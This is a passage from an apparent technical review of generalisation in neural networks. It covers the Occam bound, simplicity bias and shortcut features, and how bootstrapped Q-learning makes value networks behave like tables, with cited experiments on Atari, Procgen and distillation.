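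As the estimates for common combinations grow, the walk moves to rarer ones. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then replaces $f$ with its square root and continues with smaller corrections until $f$ is almost 1. The longest run took 645 hours.

Nearly all the settings that fit every training image have about the same test accuracy, so a setting sampled at random from them would almost certainly have that accuracy too. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of gradient descent using all the training images at each step. The results for the base model were as follows.

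| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

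The gap between random sampling and gradient descent narrows as the training set grows. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling achieves 38% of gradient descent's improvement over the 10% accuracy of guessing, and with 600 images it achieves 83%. So with 600 images, most of the improvement requires no special property of gradient descent. This supports Pakman and colleagues' view that the path gradient descent takes matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's preferences matter more as data accumulate.

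*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues for a compatible explanation, in which more data changes which solutions have a large volume. With few training images, many poor functions still fit and occupy most of the volume, even though better ones exist. More images rule out the poor ones.

The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two methods that both approach perfect accuracy must end up close together, whatever their biases. The ratio of error rates avoids this problem, but it falls on Fashion-MNIST and rises on MNIST, where, with 600 images, random sampling makes more than twice as many errors as gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network, and trained all three networks with SGD as well. The accuracy gap shrank between 30 and 300 images in every comparison, but grew between 300 and 600 in four of the twelve.

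Binary networks also differ from ordinary ones in ways that could affect the comparison. Gradient descent needs weights that can change by small amounts, so Pakman and colleagues kept continuous weights in the background during training and converted them to 1 or −1. A weakness in this method would make gradient descent look closer to random sampling than it is. The binary weights also could not grow during training, and weight growth is part of how gradient descent finds large margins. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. Their results do not establish whether the gap would close in a network with billions of continuous weights.

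Other theoretical work explains why randomly chosen weights that fit the training data should generalise. *Deep lifts* (2026) shows that large volumes of these weights in a deep network behave like the weights of a smaller network. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also seeks an explanation in the model rather than the training algorithm, and cites experiments in which SGD behaved much like uniform sampling. Such results can show that volume is enough for some generalisation, which is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD generalises better still.

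### Dependence on the order of training

A trained network's weights depend on what it learned first, unlike weights sampled at random. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two answers at once about a list of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned the easy task almost immediately and the hard one much later, but eventually got both right on every test list.

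Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last layer before the output and measured how much of the variation in its activity each answer explained. The easy answer explained far more than the hard one, although the network computed both perfectly. The easy answer's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard task alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the difference in how strongly the networks represented the two tasks but did not remove it, so both learning order and task complexity matter. Two networks can therefore behave alike on training and test data but differ internally because they learned the same tasks in a different order. The researchers found similar biases in language and image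 networks, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them.

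## When a preference for simple functions leads to correct predictions

Simple functions take up more volume in weight space, and gradient descent is also biased towards them. This preference improves predictions only if some function that is simple by the learner's measure is close to the truth. A theorem called the Occam bound states this condition precisely for any learner, including one that uses a table.

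### The Occam bound

Suppose a function gives the wrong answer in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The probability that it fits all $n$ independent examples is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. A function that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 examples. But a learner searches through a huge number of functions, and some bad ones may fit by luck.

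To allow for this, choose a prior over functions $P(f)$ before seeing the data, and a total probability $\delta$ of being misled. Each function receives a share $\delta P(f)$ of that probability. Setting $e^{-n\varepsilon} = \delta P(f)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the function's threshold. A function whose true error is above its threshold fits all the examples with probability less than $\delta P(f)$. Over all functions these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, because the prior adds up to 1. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that fits the examples satisfies

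$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

With $P(f) = 2^{-20}$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $(13.86 + 3.00)/1{,}000$, or 1.7%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves a more general form that also covers functions with some training errors. In its simplest version, the true error exceeds the training error by at most the square root of half the right-hand side, which is 9.2 percentage points with the same numbers.

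If the language used to describe functions marks where each description ends, a function with a $b$-bit description can have prior probability $2^{-b}$. The 1.7% bound then applies to any 20-bit function that fits the data, and each further bit raises it by about 0.07 percentage points. For a network, $P(f)$ can instead be the share of random weight settings that compute $f$. The bound holds however the learner found the function, including by gradient descent.

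The bound holds only if we choose the prior before seeing the data. Someone who already knew the 1,000 labels could put all the prior probability on a table that stores them and outputs "no" for every other input. The formula would then give an error bound of 0.3%, even though the table might be wrong on half of all other inputs.

McAllester (2003) stresses in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that the guarantee assumes no relation between the prior and the source of the data, but that it is poor if all the simple functions fit poorly. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a prior that favours some functions must give less probability to others. Mingard and colleagues point out that if the functions that fit the data get less than an equal share, the guarantee is worse than it would be for a learner with no preference.

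### How many examples a table needs

The grid with ten items had 102,400 states. Suppose a table stores a yes/no answer for each state, such as whether moving right is the best action, and the prior gives every way of filling in the table the same probability. Each function then has $P(f) = 2^{-102{,}400}$, so $\ln 1/P(f)$ is about 71,000 instead of 13.86, and the same 1.7% guarantee requires about 4.2 million examples.

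A direct calculation shows that the bound is loose here. If each example is a uniform draw from the $N$ states, the probability that a given entry never comes up in $n$ examples is $(1-1/N)^n$, or about $e^{-n/N}$. The table is right on every entry it has sampled and, with arbitrary default values, wrong on half of the others. Its expected error is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/N},$$

which reaches 1.7% at about 350,000 examples, a twelfth of the number from the bound. Even a table with the wrong answer in every unsampled entry would reach 1.7% at about 420,000.

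The bound is much higher because it adds up each function's chance of fitting the examples by luck, as if no two functions could fit the same examples by luck. But tables that share many wrong entries tend to do so. Langford constructs a task in which the functions err independently, and the bound is almost exact for that task. Improving the bound in general therefore requires extra information about the learning problem, such as the fact that a table's errors all lie in unsampled entries.

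The table still needs 350,000 examples, 350 times as many as the learner with the 20-bit function. But of the $2^{102{,}400}$ possible functions, at most $2^{20}$, about a million, can have a probability of $2^{-20}$ or more. The learner has this advantage only if one of those million functions fits the data.

### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new cases if the class of functions a learner can return has low capacity, meaning roughly that it can fit few of the possible labellings. Large networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is far too high for this guarantee to be useful. Training error is a poor guide, for example, when a network fits noisy labels. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, no function can predict new labels with less than 10% error. A network that fits every training label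 has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new labels is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has.

Recent explanations therefore concern the individual function that training finds. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, propose that training algorithms favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In the linear models they analyse, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and does little harm to predictions on other inputs. In the earlier example of 100 images with ten wrong labels, the shared weight is the simple part and the private weights are the spiky part.

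The philosophers Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn object to such explanations in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026). They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, although there are such theorems for the low capacity of a class of functions. Simple functions can form a class with high capacity. For example, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, but as a class they have infinite capacity. A small class, which has low capacity, can also consist entirely of complicated functions.

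The Occam bound illustrates their second case. Before seeing any data, someone could generate $2^{20}$ random tables of 102,400 entries and give each a probability of $2^{-20}$. If one of them then fitted 1,000 examples, it would have the same 1.7% guarantee as a short formula. A function's description length also depends on the language, and one could design a language that gives each of those random tables a 20-bit name. The three philosophers conclude that the label "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the task look like a general principle of method.

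*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) had already argued the opposite, that theorems known for decades explain why large networks generalise. Wilson uses the form of the Occam bound that allows training errors. To apply it, a researcher trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the network and takes the size of the compressed file as the description length. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 90%. To guarantee the same limit from 50,000 training images, the zero-error form of the bound would require a description of at most 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes.

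After their experiments with random labels, Zhang and colleagues argued that a useful measure must distinguish between learning from true labels and learning from random ones. The bound also meets this requirement. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives an error bound of 230%. This guarantees nothing, since error cannot exceed 100%. Capacity does not meet the requirement because it is a property of the class of functions and is the same for true and random labels.

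Wilson also argues that none of this is special to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 15 can overfit badly, but a penalty that grows with the power of $x$ makes it use high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. On three problems, and at every dataset size Wilson tried, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson calls this kind of preference for simple functions a soft inductive bias, because it excludes no function.

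Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn are not persuaded by these bounds. A compression bound gives a strong guarantee only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the task. They also point out that Wilson's theorem is essentially a classical result that justifies giving up some fit for simplicity, whereas the puzzle concerns networks that give up no fit.

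Both sides accept the mathematics. If a learner finds a function that fits the data and had a high prior probability, its predictions on further cases from the same source are probably good, and this requires no assumption that the world is simple. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that such a function exists, and for random labels it almost never does. Researchers can check a real dataset by compressing it. Goldblum and colleagues found in experiments that many real datasets compress well, but the reason remains unexplained.

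The three philosophers consider several answers without endorsing any. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Robert Batterman and James Woodward suggest a narrower answer for images, that real photographs share particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. If the explanation is specific to certain kinds of data, the same bias should lead to worse predictions on others.

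### Tasks on which ReLU networks do worse

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the fixed non-linear function in each unit. They replaced ReLU, which previous work had shown to be an important source of the simplicity bias, with a function made of about 50 points joined by straight lines, and learned the positions of the points separately for each dataset. An inner loop trained a new network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's results on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

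On image classification, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. This suggests that the bias of ReLU networks suits image classification very well, perhaps because researchers developed these networks largely on such tasks.

On three other kinds of task, the learned functions did clearly better, and the networks that used them generally computed more complex functions:

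- **Regression.** The images were the same, but the network had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. ReLU networks did much worse than at classification, and learned functions recovered part of the loss.
- **Tabular data.** Here a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Over 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at thresholds in single columns. Learned functions closed the gap.
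- **Arithmetic that wraps round.** On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster, and grokking essentially disappeared. The learned functions for such sums resembled sine waves.

The arithmetic result shows why the learner's own measure of simplicity matters. A very short program can add two numbers modulo 27, yet ReLU networks took a long time to generalise on this task. Across 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5% relative to the best result on each task, while ReLU averaged 19.9%.

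On some of the tabular datasets, the most accurate networks were simple, and ReLU did fairly well. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy depending on their activation function, so the learned activation functions must also have changed something not reflected in the complexity measure. The experiments used small, fully connected networks, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether larger modern architectures already weaken the bias toward simple functions in other ways.

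### Shortcuts

A network can also generalise well to new data from the same source but fail when the source changes. This can happen when it learns a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but does not reliably predict them elsewhere. For example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background. A network that classifies birds by the background will usually be right on new photographs of the same kind, but wrong about a water bird on land. The Occam bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

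Teney and colleagues tested which features networks rely on, using images that each combined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training data, either half was enough to determine the label. In one test set only the digit was informative, and in the other only the photograph was. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler feature, and scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative.

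With a suitable activation function, the networks relied more on the photograph, although they remained less accurate than networks trained on data where only the photograph was informative. After long enough training, they went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. The researchers had to find this activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, because they could not tell from the training images alone which half mattered.

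### How the amount of data changes which feature a network uses

Shortcuts are often imperfect, and a network may abandon one when it has enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by treating a network as if it were looking for the shortest two-part description of its $N$ training labels, consisting of a model $p$ and the labels encoded with its predictions. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the expected length in bits is

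$$L(p) + N\,D(p).$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that result from using the model's predictions instead of the true probabilities. If model 2 is more complex than model 1 but predicts better, it gives the shorter description once $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

Suppose three models classify birds. One uses the background, another uses the bird's shape, and the third also uses subtle signs of where each photograph was taken. Their totals in bits, using invented numbers, are as follows.

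| Model | $L(p)$ | $D(p)$ | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Shape | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 101,100 |
| Shape and location signs | 11,100 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |

The model that uses the background gives the shortest description of the data up to 2,500 examples, the one that uses shape does from there to 100,000, and the third model does beyond that. If signs of location are uninformative in photographs from new places, a classifier is most reliable when trained on between 2,500 and 100,000 examples. With fewer examples, the shortest description relies on a simple shortcut, and with more, it relies on a complicated one.

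Marty and colleagues tested both switches by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first test, the digit's shape always predicted the label correctly, while its colour did so in 75% of the images. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

In the second test, the shape predicted the label correctly in only 85% of the images. The colour was useless by itself because its meaning was reversed in half of them. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied, so the pattern and colour together determined the label exactly. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 random patterns. Networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the pattern and colour when they had more. With more patterns to memorise, they needed more data before they switched, as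 the formula predicts.

To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up their excess errors on new examples, in bits, until learning levelled off. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Across all versions of the two tests, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

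This is good evidence that networks trade off complexity and accuracy roughly as the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence about what makes a feature simple, because the estimate of $L(p)$ is based on how similar networks learn the same feature. Using Lempel–Ziv complexity instead would have been a more independent test. The networks also had only two hidden layers, and they moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

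The formula also explains why more data sometimes fails to remove a shortcut. In the images that combined a digit and a photograph, each half predicted every training label, so $D(p_1)$ and $D(p_2)$ were equal. No amount of such data would favour the more complex feature. The training data would need to include examples in which the two features predict different labels.

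## Why networks trained by Q-learning can behave like tables

A network trained on fixed labels tends to fit smooth patterns first, which helps on new inputs when the true function is smooth. Q-learning uses bootstrapped targets instead. Studies in 2020 and 2022 found that training on such targets can leave a network behaving much like a table, so that an update at one state barely changes the predictions at others. Replacing a table with a network therefore does not guarantee generalisation.

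### Bootstrapping reverses the order of learning

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the order in which bootstrapping corrects errors. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, and let the matrix $P$ hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Let $V$ list the estimated values of the states and $R$ the expected rewards. If a table receives small updates at every state equally often, its estimates change at the rate

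$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma PV - V.$$

An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values across the states that keeps its shape when each state takes the average value of its successors. The pattern is only multiplied by a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. A pattern with $\lambda = 1$ has the same value in every state the agent moves between, while one with $\lambda = -1$ changes sign at every step. Lyle and colleagues show that the error along an eigenvector shrinks as

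$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the rate is 0.1 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.9 for $\lambda = -1$. Removing 90% of the error takes 23 units of time in the first case and 1.2 in the second. With a step size of 0.1, a unit of time is about ten updates of every state.

The difference arises because the targets contain the same errors as the estimates. If every estimate is 1 too low, every target is 0.9 too low, so the update is based on a gap of only 0.1. If the estimates alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low, a state whose estimate is 1 too high has a target that is 0.9 too low, so the gap is 1.9.

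A learner can instead train on complete returns, the discounted sums of the rewards that followed each state. These returns do not depend on the learner's estimates, so every part of the error shrinks as $e^{-t}$, and removing 90% of the error takes 2.3 units of time whatever its pattern.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the first. If all estimates start at 0, the values after one unit of time are as follows.

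| | State 1 | State 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.26 | 4.74 | 1.1 |
| Learned from complete returns | 3.33 | 2.99 | 1.1 |
| Learned by bootstrapping | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

The bootstrapped estimates already include 85% of the difference between the states' values but less than 10% of their average value, so for a while two states of nearly equal value have proportionally very different estimates.

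In a network, the update kernel has the opposite effect. Suppose it is 1 between each state and itself and 0.8 between the two states, as it was for A and B in the earlier example. With fixed labels, the shared part of the error shrinks at a rate of 1.8 and the alternating part at 0.2. Bootstrapping multiplies these rates by 0.1 and 1.9, which gives 0.18 and 0.38, so the alternating part now shrinks faster. In this example, the network learns the shared part first only if the kernel between the states is greater than $\gamma$. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the kernel analysis to training in which the batches and targets change over time.

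The eigenvalue analysis leaves out two features of deep Q-learning. It assumes a fixed policy, although the policy in Q-learning changes with the estimates. It also treats a function as smooth if it changes little from one step to the next, whereas a network's kernel depends on how similar the observations are. Lyle and colleagues expect the two kinds of smoothness to agree in most tasks. An exception is going through a door between two levels of a video game, where consecutive frames can look completely different.

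The order of learning could have a lasting effect because training also changes the kernel. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network fitting rapidly varying targets early on develops features that generalise little between states. To illustrate this, they trained networks on such targets and then on a value function, and the networks interpolated badly between the training states.

### Measuring how much a network shares

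To test this account on full-sized agents, Lyle and colleagues needed a measure of how much a network shares between states. They took a set of recorded transitions, made one training step on transition $i$ from the current weights $\theta$, and noted how the predicted value of every state in the set changed. Repeating this from the same weights for each transition gives the update matrix, with entries

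$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after the step on transition $i$. Unlike the update kernel, this matrix includes the effects of the optimiser, such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one.

The update rank is the approximate rank of this matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. For a table, the matrix is diagonal and has full rank. If a single parameter determines every value, all the rows are multiples of one another and the rank is one.

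The rank has to be approximate because an exact one would not reflect most sharing. If the matrix for 100 states has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else, its exact rank is 100, the same as a table's, although one shared pattern has a strength of 80.2 and the other 99 each have a strength of 0.2. Lyle and colleagues therefore discard negligible patterns. A low rank does not guarantee good generalisation, though, because a network that gives every state the same value has a rank of one.

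Researchers trained deep Q-networks on Atari games and tracked the rank of their update matrices. In games with frequent rewards, the rank began low and rose considerably within about 5 million frames, until the matrices resembled those of tables. These networks generalised less between states after training than they had with random weights. Networks trained without reward kept a low rank throughout.

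This agrees with the theory, because without rewards the true values contain no rapid variation to fit. But a network without rewards also has almost nothing to learn, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of learning a complicated value function.

Policy-gradient methods train a network called the actor to choose actions directly, by making actions that lead to high returns more probable. Many also train a critic, which estimates values. Lyle and colleagues measured the update rank of both on the Procgen games, using ten training levels per game. When the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic had a markedly higher rank early in training in every game, though some actors overtook it later. In games such as BigFish, Heist and Miner, keeping the critic's gradients out of the actor also lowered the actor's early rank.

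### Comparing value learning with classification

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared Q-learning with ordinary classification on the same images. Their agent at first sees only an 8 by 8 pixel window at the centre of an image. At each step it can move the window in one of four directions, which reveals more of the image, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when it names the right class or after 20 steps. Training and testing use different images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the generalisation gap means the same for an agent as for a classifier with the same architecture.

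One study used the update kernel to measure interference between examples. Among classifiers, interference had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap, so networks with less interference tended to have smaller gaps. Among Q-learning agents the correlation was negative, so low interference tended to accompany a large gap, as one would expect if those networks had memorised their training data. This negative correlation was strong among agents trained on the same number of pictures, once that number was large enough, but it was too weak to show a clear trend when all training-set sizes were combined.

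Bootstrapping may not fully explain the contrast. Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two ordinary regression tasks, where the labels are fixed numbers, and again found weak negative correlations across all sizes. Some of the difference may therefore come from predicting numbers rather than classes.

Their Atari experiments are more informative about bootstrapping, because they kept the data fixed and varied the targets. The data came from expert play in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. When the targets were the expert's actual returns or its learned values, an update at one frame also reduced the error at frames up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning targets, this reduction was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers the error at neighbouring frames increased slightly.

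Bengio and colleagues then gradually reduced the bootstrapping with an algorithm called TD($\lambda$), where $\lambda$ is a setting unrelated to the eigenvalues above. When $\lambda$ is 0, the target is one real reward plus an estimate of the rest, and when it is 1, the target is the complete return. In Ms. Pac-Man, as $\lambda$ approached 1, the gradients at neighbouring frames became more alike, and each update improved the predictions for neighbouring frames more. This is good evidence that bootstrapping reduces sharing between training states, but the experiment did not test the networks on new environments.

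A small example from their paper shows why sharing updates between states is harmful when the targets are inconsistent. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, so each prediction's target is the next prediction along the path, and an update at one state moves all the predictions by nearly the same amount. If the predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each one before the last is 1 below its target, and an increase at one state moves the others in the right direction. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so any update makes about half of the predictions worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks that had both strong interference between states and frequent sign changes scored much lower. Weak interference can therefore protect training, even though it limits generalisation.

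Using more real rewards in the target has its own drawback when the data come from an older policy, because those rewards reflect the old policy's choices. On five tasks in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), the average success rate was 0% with one real reward per target, 38.4% with four and 6.1% with 64.

### Copying a trained policy into a fresh network

If the early targets make a network behave like a table, a new network trained only on the final targets should avoid this. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a trained one, the teacher. The teacher's outputs are fixed, so in the two-state example the rates return to 1.8 for the shared part and 0.2 for the alternating part.

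Lyle and colleagues first distilled deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games into student networks. The students changed their actions less than the teachers did when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens together. Students that learned only which action the teacher took were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

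They then distilled agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on ten levels of each Procgen game. The students learned from states that the teachers had visited in training, yet scored significantly higher than the teachers on unseen levels in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. In the remaining games, distillation did not widen the generalisation gap.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixed targets and the absence of bootstrapped gradients. The experiment does not establish this, because the students also began with fresh weights and learned from a finished policy. In addition, the teachers were PPO actors, not Q-networks. Bootstrapping could still affect these actors indirectly, because they shared layers with a critic and PPO used the critic's value estimates to judge their choices.

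Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) say in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that it is still not entirely clear why distillation helps, and they offer an explanation that does not involve bootstrapping. For tasks with a symmetry, such as reaching for an object from different angles, they prove a limit on how far the averaged policy of several very wide student networks can fall below the best policy on unseen tasks. The limit tightens with more students and with training states that cover more of the symmetry. The teacher must be optimal on the training tasks but can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

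With a simulated robot arm, a single student's average return on unseen tasks was 0.78. Averaging ten students raised it to 0.86 and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98, while the return on the training tasks stayed at 1.17. In a harder version, adding random starting poses within the same training tasks raised a single student's return on unseen tasks from 0.39 to 0.49. Averaging ten students trained on varied data also beat the teacher significantly on unseen layouts of Four Rooms, a small grid environment. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher. Distillation can therefore improve generalisation even if bootstrapping did not harm the teacher.

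### Larger networks and simpler architectures

Later work has shown that network size matters too. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained value networks on simulated robots, with layers from 256 to 4,096 units wide. Larger batches, meaning more transitions per update, reduced the error on the training data at every network size. But in the small networks they eventually raised the error on held-out transitions, while the large networks could use much larger batches before this happened. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* reproduces the finding that larger batches can harm bootstrapped learning.

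To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first one's targets. The second network's held-out error depended more on the first network's size than on its own. They conclude that small networks produce poor targets, and they reject memorisation as the explanation. In their account, a small network cannot separate its predictions for different states, so fitting some targets worsens its fit to others. This interference is the opposite of how a table behaves, so a high held-out error does not by itself show that a value network has become table-like.

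Bootstrapping can also help an agent generalise by combining parts of different journeys. If one journey leads from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, a table trained by bootstrapping can pass the value of the garden back to the kitchen, which a table trained on the complete returns of those two journeys cannot do. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested whether this difference persists in networks. The agents learned to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another test, they learned with some boxes already in place and then had to move them all.

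Networks trained on complete returns could also combine experience in this way. Bootstrapping did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference. These tests used new combinations of starts and goals on a familiar grid, so they do not show how bootstrapping affects performance on new layouts.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the preference for simple functions through the architecture. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) rescale each input by its running average and spread, add a direct linear path from input to output, and normalise the features before the final layer. They measured simplicity before training by drawing 100 sets of random weights, computing the outputs on a grid of 90,000 inputs and splitting those outputs into waves. Architectures whose outputs contained mostly slow waves scored higher, and SimBa scored above the three alternatives they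 tried.

In tests on three simulated humanoid tasks, using an algorithm that learns Q-values by bootstrapping, increasing network size from 0.1 to 17 million weights reduced performance with a standard network but improved it with the SimBa architecture. Among the four architectures compared, those with higher simplicity scores also gained more from extra width. However, normalisation also keeps training numerically stable, so a comparison of four architectures cannot establish that simplicity caused the gains.

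SimBa's successor, SimbaV2, fixes the length of the weight and feature vectors. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents it mainly as a way to stabilise training. SimbaV2 averaged 0.848 on 57 control tasks, compared with 0.818 for the version of SimBa that used the most compute. Both studies tested agents on the tasks they had trained on, so the results do not measure generalisation to new environments.

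### Controlled bootstrapping

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports results on unseen levels for a modified form of Q-learning. It starts from a feedback loop that arises when a network generalises between states. Suppose action $a$ earns a reward $r$ in state $s$ and leads to a similar state $s'$. Raising $Q(s,a)$ also raises $Q(s',a)$, because the network treats the two states alike. The maximum in the target then tends to select $a$ again, which raises $Q(s,a)$ further. If the agent keeps replaying this transition, the estimate approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, even if the reward can occur only once.

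The main change excludes $a$ from the maximum whenever the reward is positive. This breaks the loop, but it makes the target too low where repeating the action is best, as in a corridor with a reward on every square. The method also trains several networks, uses one to select the next action and another to evaluate it, and caps the targets. If a few weights in a layer grow far larger than the rest, it resets that layer.

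Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the standard Procgen test and compared their agents with the PPO scores from the benchmark's original paper.

| Normalised score on unseen levels | Controlled bootstrapping | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over games | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Mean of the middle half of scores | 0.39 | 0.27 |

A method based on Q-learning can therefore generalise to new levels at least as well as this policy-gradient baseline. The gains were largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to sparse rewards and the need for exploration and long-range planning. The table compares the complete method with PPO, not with ordinary Q-learning, so it does not show how much controlling the bootstrapping, using multiple networks and resetting them each contribute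 to the improvement.

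## How many training environments a network needs

The Procgen comparison between controlled bootstrapping and PPO used 200 training levels per game. To measure the effect of that number, researchers train each agent on a fixed set of generated levels, vary the number of levels in the set, and test the agent on levels outside it with no further learning. They need these held-out levels because an agent that has memorised a route through every training level can earn the same training reward as one that has learned to play.

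A table indexed by whole observations cannot pass this test, because its entries for an unseen level still hold their initial values, as with the new maps in the grid example. A network's score on held-out levels can rise when it trains on more levels.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure this rise. The character starts at the far left of a level, with a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin earns a reward. The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one group on an unlimited supply.

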